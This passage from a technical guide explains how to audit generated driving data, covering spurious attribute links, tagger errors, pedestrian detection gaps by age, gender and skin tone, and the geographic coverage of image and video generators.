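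If night and pedestrians were independent, 10% of the 2,000 pedestrian images, or 200, would be at night. There are only 50, so the lift is 50/200, or 0.25. The totals alone would not show this. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that 27.5% of its real driving clips show night, but that share doesn't indicate how many night clips contain pedestrians.

A model trained on these images can learn to treat darkness as evidence that no pedestrian is present. Night appears in 2.5% of the images with pedestrians and 11.9% of those without, so darkness multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.025 / 0.119, or about 0.21. Darkness would therefore lower a 50% probability of a pedestrian to about 17%, by the same arithmetic as in the wheelchair example. An object detector can use the darkness around a box as a similar cue.

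The detector also learns what people look like at night from only 50 images. Giving those images more weight in training can correct the odds, but it adds no new clothing, poses or lighting.

In *Beyond Objects*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such links lowered a classifier's accuracy on 100 aircraft types. They fine-tuned a generator on ten photographs of each type, captioned with the background and pose, and used it to make training images. Accuracy was 64.38% when each type appeared only with backgrounds and poses from its own photographs, and 73.78% when the backgrounds and poses came from the photographs of all types.

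Much of that gain came from greater variety, since 100 backgrounds and poses invented by a language model gave 72.10%. A small set of generic descriptions, which removed the link but added little variety, gave 66.53%. This suggests the link itself lowered the score by about two percentage points, though the two sets of prompts differed in other ways.

Yang and colleagues express the remedy as a formula,

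P(X | do(Y)) = Σ_z P(X | Y, z) · P(z)

where *X* is the image, *Y* the class and *z* the background and pose. Ordinary sampling would use P(z | Y), which preserves the link. For the night example, the developer would choose the lighting of each pedestrian scene from the overall share of night images, and so request 200 night scenes among the 2,000.

Before acting on a lift, the tester should check how certain it is. If the images are independent, a count of 50 has a 95% range of roughly 36 to 64, which puts the lift between 0.18 and 0.32. Frames from one video are not independent, so the tester should count clips instead. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes more than 150 tags, which form over 11,000 pairs, and a test at the 5% level could flag hundreds of them by chance. Checking the flagged pairs on a second batch of generated images helps to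 rule these out.

### When the tagger creates the link

In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as weather taggers on real frames from northern Europe, 100 per condition. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Condition | Correct by day (%) | Correct at night (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89 | 90 |
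| Dense fog | 96 | 65 |
| Light fog | 56 | 9 |
| Clear | 75 | 21 |

If the tagger's error rate for one attribute depends on a second, the two can appear linked when they are not. Suppose that 10% of the 10,000 images have light fog, both by day and by night. At these rates, and ignoring false alarms, the tagger would find 504 of the 900 foggy day images and 9 of the 100 foggy night images. Since 10% of all images are at night, about 51 of the 513 tagged images should be too. Only 9 are, so the lift would be 0.18 even though fog and darkness are independent.

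Using the same tagger on real images cancels this error only if it makes the same mistakes on both sets. It may not, for example if the generator draws fog more distinctly than a camera records it. The tester should therefore label a sample of each set by hand, with separate samples for day and night. If the tagger finds a share *s* of true cases and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the others, an observed share *q* corresponds to a true share of

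(q − f) / (s − f)

For light fog at night, where *s* is 9%, the correction depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. With 9 detections in 1,000 night images, the estimate is 10% if the false-alarm rate is zero, but below zero if the rate is 1%. For a tag like this, the tester needs hand labels or a better tagger.

A second tagger may share the first one's errors. Each of the three taggers that Yoo and colleagues tested was right on less than 10% of the night frames with light fog. Choi and colleagues had better results with product photographs. One of the study's authors served as the human annotator and agreed with 92.3% of the tags.

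Other errors come from how the tester defines the tags or words the question. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road. Separate tags for falling snow and snow on the ground would avoid that confusion. Teotia and colleagues found that the background affected the score when they asked about "a metal dining table in a living room", so they asked only about "a metal dining table". When the tagger cannot determine an attribute, it should return "unknown", as in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, because counting such cases as "absent" would distort the lift.

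### Editing one attribute at a time

Counterfactual editing tests whether the detector uses a link between attributes. The tester changes one attribute of an image, keeps the rest fixed, and compares the detector's confidence in the same object before and after the edit.

For the night example, the tester can darken real daytime images that contain labelled pedestrians. *FACTOR* (2026) does this with a fixed formula that raises every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power greater than 1, and it simulates haze by blending in a uniform colour. Such formulas leave no generator fingerprint and do not move objects, but they cannot add headlights, glare or reflections.

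Darkening also hides detail, so this test needs the same baseline as the autoencoder round trip, a detector trained only on real data. If average confidence in pedestrians falls from 0.80 to 0.40 in the tested detector and from 0.80 to 0.65 in the baseline, the excess drop is 0.25. If confidence in cars falls equally in both detectors, the problem is specific to pedestrians. The tester still has to determine whether the excess drop comes from a learned link or from too few examples of people in the dark. One way to check is to retrain with the existing night pedestrians weighted more heavily and see whether the excess drop shrinks.

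A generator can make more realistic edits, but it may change more than the tester requested. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used a generator to test detectors that find vehicles in aerial images. They sampled scene type, season and weather evenly, generated the images, tagged them, and then edited single attributes to fill gaps. Editing made the distribution of scene types and seasons more even, but the imbalance in weather almost doubled, possibly because the generator could not produce some combinations. In one failed edit, changing cloudy weather to sunny also changed the positions and colours of the cars.

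Panev and colleagues then scored each slice of the 5,453 images separately. All nine combinations of detector and training set were weak on urban scenes. Adding real images of the weak scene types raised AP by up to 13.4 points, but this gain was measured on generated test images and may differ on real ones.

When an edit targets a single object, the tester can check that the changes stayed inside the object's outline, as *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does with segmentation masks. An edit from day to night changes every pixel, so the tester has to compare tags and object positions instead, and discard images in which anything besides the time of day changed. The tester can measure the effect of the generator's fingerprint by requesting an edit with no visible change.

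If the suspected cue is the background, the tester can move the object to a different one. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates this for training. One network separates objects from backgrounds, and the software fills the holes the objects leave, then recombines objects and backgrounds. The method improved image classifiers even when no training image broke the original link between object and background. In road scenes, the tester would also have to match the lighting, scale and ground contact, or the detector could learn to rely on signs of pasting.

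### Telling harmful links from regularities of the road

Pedestrians may really be scarcer at night on the roads where the vehicle will drive. Suppose that 10,000 real images include 2,500 night images, 2,000 with pedestrians and 400 with both. If the two attributes were independent, 500 images would be expected to have both, so the real lift is 0.8. The lift in the generated set is 0.25, which suggests that the generator strengthened a real tendency about threefold. Choi and colleagues treat such amplification as the harm, rather than every difference between groups.

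The real set must represent the roads the model is intended for, and many training sets do not. *X-World 1.6*, for instance, reports a 9.5% share of rain but cautions that its figures describe clips selected for fine-tuning, not how often such conditions occur.

Even an accurate association can be harmful if it lowers a detector's confidence that a person visible in the dark is a person. The deciding evidence is the miss rate on real images that go against the association, in this case images of pedestrians at night. The developer can retrain with the association removed and compare miss rates. If night misses fall and daytime misses don't rise, there is a good case for removing the association, however common it is on the road.

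Some links should stay in the training data. Rain wets the road, so images of heavy rain on dry asphalt would teach the detector about a scene that cameras rarely record. A driving policy also needs some links that a detector can do without, such as other drivers' tendency to slow down in snow. For test data, the choice depends on what is being measured. Estimating the overall miss rate requires conditions in their real proportions, while measuring the miss rate for pedestrians at night requires many more such images than an ordinary drive provides.

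## Auditing how pedestrians are represented and detected

If a generator rarely draws children, a detector trained on its images may miss more of them. To check this, a developer needs to know how often a detector trained on real images misses each group of pedestrians, how often the generator draws each group, and how the miss rates change when generated images are added to the training data. Researchers have published many measurements of detectors and general image generators, but very few of how generated images affect the detectors trained on them.

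### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 real street images from four datasets. They labelled people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. This is a difference of 20.14 percentage points, which Li and colleagues write as "20.14%", and it means the detectors missed children 85% more often than adults.

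The average hides large differences between detectors, as these five show:

| Detector | Adults missed (%) | Children missed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 29.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 16.6 |

The two most accurate detectors missed children about five times as often as adults, so a developer can't assume that a better detector will close the gap.

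The overall gap in miss rates between women and men was only 1.19 percentage points and not statistically significant. The detectors missed 17.3% of women and 17.2% of men by day, but 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night. All eight detectors missed a larger share of women than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. An audit that reports gender and lighting separately would not show this nighttime gap.

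Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children fill fewer pixels. They show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, but they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size. They also repeated the analysis with as few as 20% of the adults to check whether the scarcity of children (591 of 20,115 people) had distorted the result. The gap in miss rates remained, but this is weak evidence against distortion, because removing adults at random should leave the adult miss rate about the same.

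The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) first raised the concern for driving data and found gaps of 4 to 10% in AP, always in favour of people with lighter skin. However, the validation set contained only 100 people with darker skin, and the paper estimates that the AP for that group could be off by 0.17, which is more than the gap. The same pattern did appear in the larger training set and across various models.

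Li and colleagues found a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, with detectors missing 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people. They appear to have reused Wilson and colleagues' labels, since their counts of 2,724 and 789 people match the earlier training set. The gaps are not directly comparable because the two studies used different detectors and Wilson and colleagues measured AP, while Li and colleagues measured miss rate. These results don't support a general claim about skin tone in either direction, so developers have to measure the gap on their own detectors.

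Pose also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and used marked joint positions to work out each person's pose. The detectors missed people more often when they stood with their legs together, kept their elbows straight or appeared side-on. The side-on result is the most worrying for safety because people crossing in front of a vehicle usually appear side-on.

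Hidden legs reduced detection more than a hidden head or arms. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN missed 8.1% of all pedestrians. Its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden and 5.2 points higher when a wrist was. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also repeated their analysis on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall to check whether the pose gaps held for people who appear larger in the image.

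### Which people generators draw

For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 portraits with eight text-to-image models. Some prompts named an emotion and others asked only for "a person". With the plain prompt, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces from six of the models, while children and people over 60 were scarce. The ages are estimates from a classifier that was 73% accurate across three test collections and less accurate on the two that included children, though most of its errors were between neighbouring age groups.

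Some combinations of attributes were rarer than their separate rates would suggest. Of the faces Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated, 97.4% were young, 17.2% were women and 13.9% were Black. If these attributes were independent, 2.3% of the faces would be young Black women, but only 0.6% were. That is a lift of about 0.26, close to the 0.25 for pedestrians at night in the earlier example.

Four of the models came from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Wei and colleagues averaged the output of each group and compared the two averages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence was close to zero, at 0.006 for gender, 0.023 for race and 0.031 for age. Pairs of models from the same group differed much more on gender and race, by 0.13 to 0.46 on average.

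This comparison makes the two groups look more alike than they are, because averaging a generator that draws mostly men with one that draws mostly women gives a balanced result. It does show that a generator's country of origin is a poor predictor of which people it will leave out. The language of the prompt can matter more. Kolors, a Chinese model, drew 46.2% women when prompted in English and 0.3% when prompted in Chinese.

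Commercial image generators can also have opposite gender defaults. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two of them the same four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew 93.7% women, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew 70.6% men. A classifier labelled about 96% of the people from both generators as white, and neither generator drew many children or older people. Changing "a human being" to "someone" moved GPT Image 1.5 from 99.2% men to 72.5% women, so an audit that uses a single prompt can be misleading.

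Portraits are a long way from street scenes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmergencyBias*, came closer by asking seven generators for emergencies, including car accidents and falls on a city street. When the prompt did not describe the people, the generators produced these shares:

| Group | Person in danger (%) | Nearest bystander (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 85.7 | 69.0 |
| Older | 7.9 | 3.4 |
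| Dark skin | 4.8 | 6.3 |

To compare these scenes with ordinary ones, Tang and colleagues used a score that averages how far each group's share *p_i* lies from an equal split among *n* groups:

score = (1/n) · Σ_i |p_i − 1/n|

The score, averaged over gender, age and skin tone, was 22.1 points in emergency scenes and 13.8 in matched scenes without an emergency. Developers generate data largely to obtain dangerous events, so an audit of ordinary scenes could understate the skew in the data they will use.

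However, an equal split is a poor target for road data, because older people do not make up a third of pedestrians. Tang and colleagues also sorted people into young, middle-aged and older, with no category for children, so their results do not cover the group with the largest detection gap.

All these audits cover general image generators. A driving generator that works from a recorded layout has less freedom, because the layout fixes how many pedestrians appear and how large they are. But NVIDIA's layouts have one "person" class for all ages, so unless the caption gives more detail, the generator has to infer a child from a small box and could draw a small adult instead.

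Pedestrians from some driving generators may be too crude to audit by age or skin tone. *WorldLens* (2025) reports average pedestrian realism scores between 2.3 and 2.4 out of 10 for six driving world models published in 2024 and 2025. Newer generators may do better, but an audit should still record how many generated people the annotators could not classify.

### Whether the skew reaches the trained model

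Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested this directly, though not with detectors. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new image from each caption in a set of 2.8 million captioned web images. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the real images with generated ones, and trained a model to match images with text at each stage. They also trained two captioning models on a smaller dataset treated the same way.

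The bias did not grow steadily as generated images replaced real ones. The gap between age groups in finding the right image for a caption widened, but the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the results for the image-matching model showed no clear trend.

Results also differed between the two captioning models. Chen and colleagues measured how much better a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from the model's captions than from human ones, after masking words that revealed it. For one model, this measure rose from 1.1 with only real images to 3.1 with only generated ones. For the other, it was 2.2 in both cases.

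Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the real images were already skewed, so generated images with a similar skew would change little. In one dataset, for example, 9,873 annotated images showed people with lighter skin and 1,096 showed people with darker skin. The other is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in groups, which removed the cues a model would need to learn differences by gender or age. They did not test either explanation in a separate experiment. If blurring did help, the benefit could disappear with a generator that draws faces clearly.

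The explanation from existing skew is easy to express for pedestrians. If children make up a share *r* of the people in the real data and *g* of those in the generated data, and generated people make up a share α of the total, then the combined share is

(1 − α) · r + α · g

Suppose 15% of the people on the street are children, but only 3% of the people in the real data are. If half of the people in the combined data are generated, a generator that produces 1% children lowers the share to 2%, while one that produces 5% raises it to 4%, though both underrepresent children. Comparing a generator only with census figures, as many audits do, therefore doesn't show whether it will make a particular training set better or worse.

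The share of children in the generated images is only part of the problem, since those children may also look wrong or all look alike. Chen and colleagues trained their models to match or describe images, not to detect people in them, and they replaced the real images only once, without training a new generator on the resulting data.

*WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence closer to detection. The researchers used the game engine Unity to render people in wheelchairs, with movements from motion capture and from a model that turns text into motion. Thirteen wheelchair users rated how easy and how common the movements were. The researchers then fine-tuned a model that finds people and their joints, and tested it on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users from YouTube videos.

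| Data used for fine-tuning | AP for boxes | AP for joints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 63.1 |
| Rendered people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Rendered wheelchair users, basic version | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Rendered wheelchair users, best result for boxes | 69.8 | 66.6 |

The basic version used the same human models and backgrounds as the rendered people without wheelchairs, so the wheelchairs and seated movements probably explain most of the difference between those two rows. The able-bodied data also lowered both scores below the original model's. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that synthetic data that leaves out a group can make a model worse at recognising that group.

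The gain in box AP probably overstates how many more people the model found. The original model already scored 63.1 for joints, which would be hard to achieve if it had missed most of the people. Much of the improvement may therefore come from boxes that fit a seated person better. The simulator also gives everyone four limbs, so it leaves out wheelchair users with amputations. Because its images come from a game engine, the experiment does not show how a learned video generator would perform.

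*BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026), the closest study with a driving generator, examines pose. Azer and Flohr used NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5 to turn simulated street scenes into realistic video. A pedestrian's bounding box or outline does not determine which way they face, so the generator can turn them around or change the position of their limbs. Because the simulator records every joint, Azer and Flohr could measure these errors exactly.

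For pedestrians within 15 metres, giving the generator a map that labels the body part at each pixel raised the share of correctly placed joints by 22% compared with depth guidance alone. The study also reports that accurate poses go with better pedestrian detection, which matters because detectors already perform worse on some poses than others.

The body map uses one standard body shape, scaled to fit each person. A child would therefore appear as a shrunken version of that body, although the depth map would still show the child's own outline. Azer and Flohr did not compare age groups. No published study appears to have counted how many pedestrians from each group a driving generator draws, and then measured how its output changes a detector's miss rate for each group on real roads.

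### Running the audit

A developer can make that measurement for a single generator and detector. The first step is to choose groups, and the evidence above suggests children, older people, wheelchair users and women at night. Annotators must be able to recognize each group in the image. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators cannot reliably identify it from a vehicle's camera, although wheelchairs are usually visible. Combinations such as "child at night" need their own rows in the results.

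Two annotators should then label the people in the real training images, the generated images and the real test images, using the same instructions and without seeing each other's answers. A third person can settle disagreements. Simple agreement is a poor check for rare groups. If each annotator labels 3% of people as children at random, they will still agree 94.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

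κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. With 97% agreement, κ would be only 0.48. Li and colleagues' annotators reached a κ of at least 0.83 for age and 0.80 for gender.

Human annotators, like automatic taggers, need a "cannot tell" option. When Wilson and colleagues had skin tone labelled, even the same annotator gave different answers when shown the same small image again. The researchers therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which made the labels more reliable but left out people farther away.

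Before interpreting a gap, the developer should compare people of similar size. Suppose the test gives these miss rates:

| Height in the image | Share of children | Share of adults | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 110 pixels | 80% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 110 pixels or more | 20% | 60% | 15% | 10% |

Overall, the detector misses 35% of children and 18% of adults, a gap of 17 points. Within the two size bands, the gaps are 10 and 5 points. Weighting these gaps by the share of children in each band gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points. The other 8 points arise because more of the children are small in the image. Generating more training images of children might reduce the 9 points, while a sharper camera might do more to reduce the other 8. The same calculation works for occlusion and pose.

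The size-adjusted gap helps find the cause, but it should not replace the original gap when judging safety. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in an image as a 1.76-metre adult at 32 metres. Matching by pixel size therefore compares a nearby child with a more distant adult, but the vehicle must detect both in time to stop, so the developer should also report miss rates at equal distances.

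Real images rarely show different people in otherwise identical scenes. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) therefore used the simulator CARLA to vary pedestrians' skin tone, body size and gender while controlling fog and light. This helps separate the effects of a person's appearance from those of the surrounding conditions. Because the pedestrians are rendered, developers should confirm any gap in detection on real images.

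To see whether the generator's skew has reached the detector, the developer trains one detector on real data and another on the same real data plus the generated data, and tests both on the same real images. Suppose the results are:

| Group | Share of people in real training data | Share in generated data | Missed after real data only | Missed after adding generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 97% | 99% | 18% | 15% |
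| Children | 3% | 1% | 35% | 36% |

The gap has grown from 17 to 21 points. Part of this increase may be due to chance, so the developer should train each detector several times and include enough children in the test set to detect a change of this size. Wilson and colleagues trained each of their models ten times.

Even if the increase in the gap is reliable, the shortage of children may not be the cause, because the generator may also draw children badly. To help separate these causes, the developer can train a third detector on the same amount of generated data, but with children making up 3% of the people, as in the real data. If the gap returns to about 17 points, the shortage was probably responsible. If it stays near 21, the developer should look at how the generated children differ from real ones in shape, pose and variety.

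## Auditing which places and road types are missing

A detector or policy trained on data from a few countries will encounter unfamiliar signs, lane markings, signals, vehicles and road surfaces elsewhere. Traffic may drive on the other side of the road, and people may walk through slow traffic instead of using a marked crossing.

Some of these differences create a gap in appearance, such as a type of minibus that is missing from the detector's training data. Others create a gap in rules and behaviour, where the detector identifies every object correctly but the policy still does the wrong thing. For example, in most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in Germany this requires a special sign. A policy that learned the American rule could recognise a German red light and still turn right illegally. Miss rates on local images reveal gaps in appearance,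 but finding gaps in behaviour requires recordings of how local traffic moves.

### Testing European models on other continents

Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, tested six models trained on Cityscapes, whose images come from Germany and neighbouring countries. Four of the models outline objects pixel by pixel, and two draw boxes around them. They tested the models on 10,547 street images from six continents, taken from Mapillary Vistas.

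For each real object, the researchers took the best-matching prediction of the same class and divided the area it shared with the object by the total area the two covered. An object with no matching prediction scored 0. Average scores for people and cars were similar on every continent. Scores for buses, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and riders varied much more and were generally lowest in Africa and Asia.

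Under this scoring, a perfectly outlined bus with the label "car" scores 0. To separate such classification errors from errors in locating the object, Nair and colleagues merged similar classes (car, bus and truck; motorcycle and bicycle; person and rider) and scored the same predictions again. These are the results for one segmentation model:

| Class | Europe | Africa | Gap | Europe, merged | Africa, merged | Gap, merged |
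|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

Merging almost closed the gap for buses, but only about half of it for motorcycles and less than a third for riders and trucks.

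Nair and colleagues measured variation across all six continents by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean. For the model in the table, merging reduced this variation by 10% for bicycles and 90% for buses, with the other three affected classes in between. They conclude that classification errors are the main cause of the geographic differences. Their figures support this for buses, but merging removed less than half of the variation for every other affected class in all four segmentation models. In Faster R-CNN, one of the box-drawing models, merging increased the variation for buses by 32% because it helped more on other continents than in Europe.

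The African sample was small, with 154 images containing 80 buses and 128 motorcycles. The study did not cover signs or signals, because the datasets do not label them individually.

The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the task. Nair and colleagues cite earlier work in which 3D box detectors trained on German data performed 36% worse on American data. This was because cars differ in size and shape between the two countries, which makes the box wrong even when the class is right.

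### Whether to merge or relabel classes

Minibuses are common in Africa and resemble large cars or vans that European annotators might label "car". Many motorcycles in Africa and Asia have thin wheels and resemble European bicycles. Nair and colleagues therefore suggest coarser labels, such as "four-wheeler", for developers who must use a regional model elsewhere without retraining it.

A broad label may be enough to avoid a collision, but a policy often needs a narrower one, because passengers may step out from behind a stopped bus and a motorcycle can accelerate much faster than a bicycle. A developer can keep both levels, with "bus" inside "four-wheeler", so that the planning software can use the broader class when the detector has low confidence in the narrower one. Reporting a score for each level also helps with diagnosis. If only the narrow score is low, the detector finds the objects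 but needs better labels or more local examples to name them, whereas if both are low, it is failing to find or outline them.

Relabelling helps less with generated data. A generator that learned the word "bus" from European recordings will probably fill a box labelled "bus" with a European bus, whatever location the caption gives. Adding a "minibus" label helps only if the generator was also trained on images of the local vehicles.

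### What generators draw when a prompt names a place

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used four image generators to make 160,000 images, covering ten everyday subjects in each of 16 countries, with prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria". It then used a vision-language model to answer fixed questions about each image. On a sample of 240 questions, the model's answers matched the majority of human annotators 86% of the time.

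Across the generators, 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved one. In pictures of shopfronts, Stable Diffusion 3 drew a sidewalk by default for every country except Nigeria, where results were more mixed and leaned towards no sidewalk. A detector trained on such images could learn to associate pedestrians with sidewalks in 15 of the countries, where people also walk in the road.

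To measure variety, Basu and colleagues calculated

score = (e^H − 1) / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of possible answers to a question and *H* is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they are all the same and highest when they are evenly split. The score runs from 0 to 1. If 95% of images show a sidewalk, it is 0.22, and it is also 0.22 if 95% show none. A tester should therefore compare the underlying shares with real roads as well. The average score for backgrounds was 0.31 in the generated images and 0.42 in a geographically varied set of real photographs. Most generated backgrounds were quiet and empty, even behind cars, so these generators may be a poor source of crowded streets.

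Prompts for a whole country can also hide places that the generator is able to draw. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, requested street-view photographs of "USA", each of the 50 states and each state capital, with 150 images per prompt from each of two generators. A pretrained network turned every image into a list of numbers. The researchers then compared pairs of prompts using the Fréchet distance,

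d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ is the average of a prompt's images and Σ, the covariance, describes how they vary around it. For the generator FLUX.1-schnell, the distance from the "USA" images ranged from 332 for New Jersey to 2,595 for Hawaii. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it ranged from 414 for Illinois to 3,353 for Arizona.

Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the national prompt produces a narrow set of images of dense city streets and leaves out deserts, tropical places and small towns. The distances show which states the "USA" images resemble, but don't directly measure how varied those images are. The "dense city" description is also imperfect, since California and Florida were among the five states farthest from "USA" for FLUX.1-schnell. A tester can measure variety directly by comparing Tr(Σ), the total variance, for the national images with that of an equally large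 mixture of the state images.

Naming a smaller place does not always solve the problem. FLUX.1-schnell gave the small state capitals of Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking architecture, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew Olympia, Washington, with ancient Greek-style buildings.

*Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* found much less geographic bias in generated video than Liu and Zhang (2026) expected. They used OpenAI's Sora 2 to make a four-second video of each of 500 tourist attractions. Human raters then scored the videos from 0 to 5 against reference photographs. The average score was 3.00 for Africa, 2.93 for Asia, 3.02 for Europe, 3.60 for Oceania and 3.62 for the Americas.

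Liu and Zhang call these results relatively uniform because they treat differences of less than one point as unimportant. But the gap between the Americas and Asia was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.99, so a slightly stricter tolerance would have changed their conclusion. The African average comes from only eight attractions. The prompts also supplied much of the local detail, because a language model had described each reference photograph in three to six sentences. The results are a reason not to assume that every generator is much worse outside Europe and North America. But famous landmarks are heavily photographed, and a generator that can draw one may still have been trained on few images of ordinary roads nearby.

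Training data is a likely source of these gaps. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used a language model to identify the country named in captions from three large English-language image collections. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American countries. In one collection's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so developers may find more varied source material by searching in local languages. More than half of the English captions named no place, which limits what caption counts can show.

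### What developers disclose about coverage

For driving generators, the most useful figure is the number of hours recorded in each place. Wayve's first driving generator, GAIA-1, learned from 4,700 hours of video recorded in London between 2019 and 2023, according to the survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024). Russell and colleagues trained GAIA-2 on recordings made with five types of vehicle in Britain, the United States and Germany. These include driving on both the left and the right, but no roads outside Europe and North America. A list of countries does not show how many hours came from each, or how many were recorded on city streets and how many on rural roads.

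Neither Waymo's announcement nor Google DeepMind's, *Genie 3* by Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), gives countries or hours for Genie 3's pretraining videos. DeepMind's announcement does list some of the model's limitations. Genie 3 is "currently unable to simulate real-world locations with perfect geographic accuracy", and text is often legible only when the prompt supplies the words, which matters for road signs.

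One way around this is to start from real images of the place. In May 2026, Google began letting users of its Project Genie prototype start a world from Street View photographs, at first only for places in the United States (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). Waymo's model can convert ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data, and its examples include a drive in Norway. The source images show the model what local roads look like, but it must still invent anything they don't show.

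A developer who uses another generator, such as one of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, should ask the supplier for hours by country, road type and side of driving. If the supplier cannot provide them, the audit should record "unknown" instead of zero.

### Filling in a coverage grid

The developer starts the audit by working with local drivers to list the conditions in the area where the vehicle will operate. For each condition, the developer counts the hours of real source video used to train the generator, the generated clips, and the real local clips available for testing.

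Suppose a company plans to run delivery vehicles in Nairobi and generates 1,000 clips with the prompt "a busy street in Nairobi, Kenya". A grid with one row per country would show 1,000 clips for Kenya and look complete. A grid with one row per condition might look like this:

| Condition | Real source hours | Generated clips tagged with it | Clips correct on local review | Real local test clips |
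|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic keeps left | 900 | 620 | 610 | 400 |
| Unpaved road | 3 | 700 | 450 | 60 |
| Readable local signs | 0 | 340 | 2 | 150 |
| Minibus stopping for passengers | 0 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| People crossing through slow traffic | 1 | 40 | 8 | 100 |

A clip can count in several rows. The 900 hours of left-hand traffic all come from Britain, so they contain no Kenyan vehicles or signs. The developer should check the 380 clips not tagged as left-hand traffic and discard any in which traffic keeps to the right. Unpaved roads appear in 70% of the clips, which may reflect a stereotype more than the streets on the delivery routes. Most of the "minibuses" are European vans. Only five clips in 1,000 show the correct kind of minibus, so getting another hundred would take about 20,000 more clips, and recording real minibuses is probably better.

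Local reviewers matter because outsiders may accept a stereotype as accurate. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected more than 65,000 judgements of real and generated images from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Annotators in different places often disagreed about whether exaggerated, stereotypical scenes represented a region. Hall and colleagues recommend using reviewers from inside and outside the region and keeping their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. For a factual question, such as whether a sign exists in Kenya, the developer can also check the official road code.

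The generated clips may not help even when the grid is well filled. The developer can check this by repeating the with-and-without comparison used for pedestrian groups, this time on local recordings and for each row that has enough examples. For instance, adding clips of unpaved roads might improve detection on those roads but worsen it on paved ones.

Checking behaviour requires measuring movement. For people who cross through traffic, one measurement is the time gap, which is the distance to the approaching vehicle divided by its speed when the person steps out. If the vehicle is 30 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, the gap is three seconds. Suppose the median gap is three seconds in local recordings but six in the generated clips. Even if every sign and vehicle in the clips looked right, a policy trained on them would learn to expect pedestrians to wait when many would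 step out.

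## Checking what happens to rare objects

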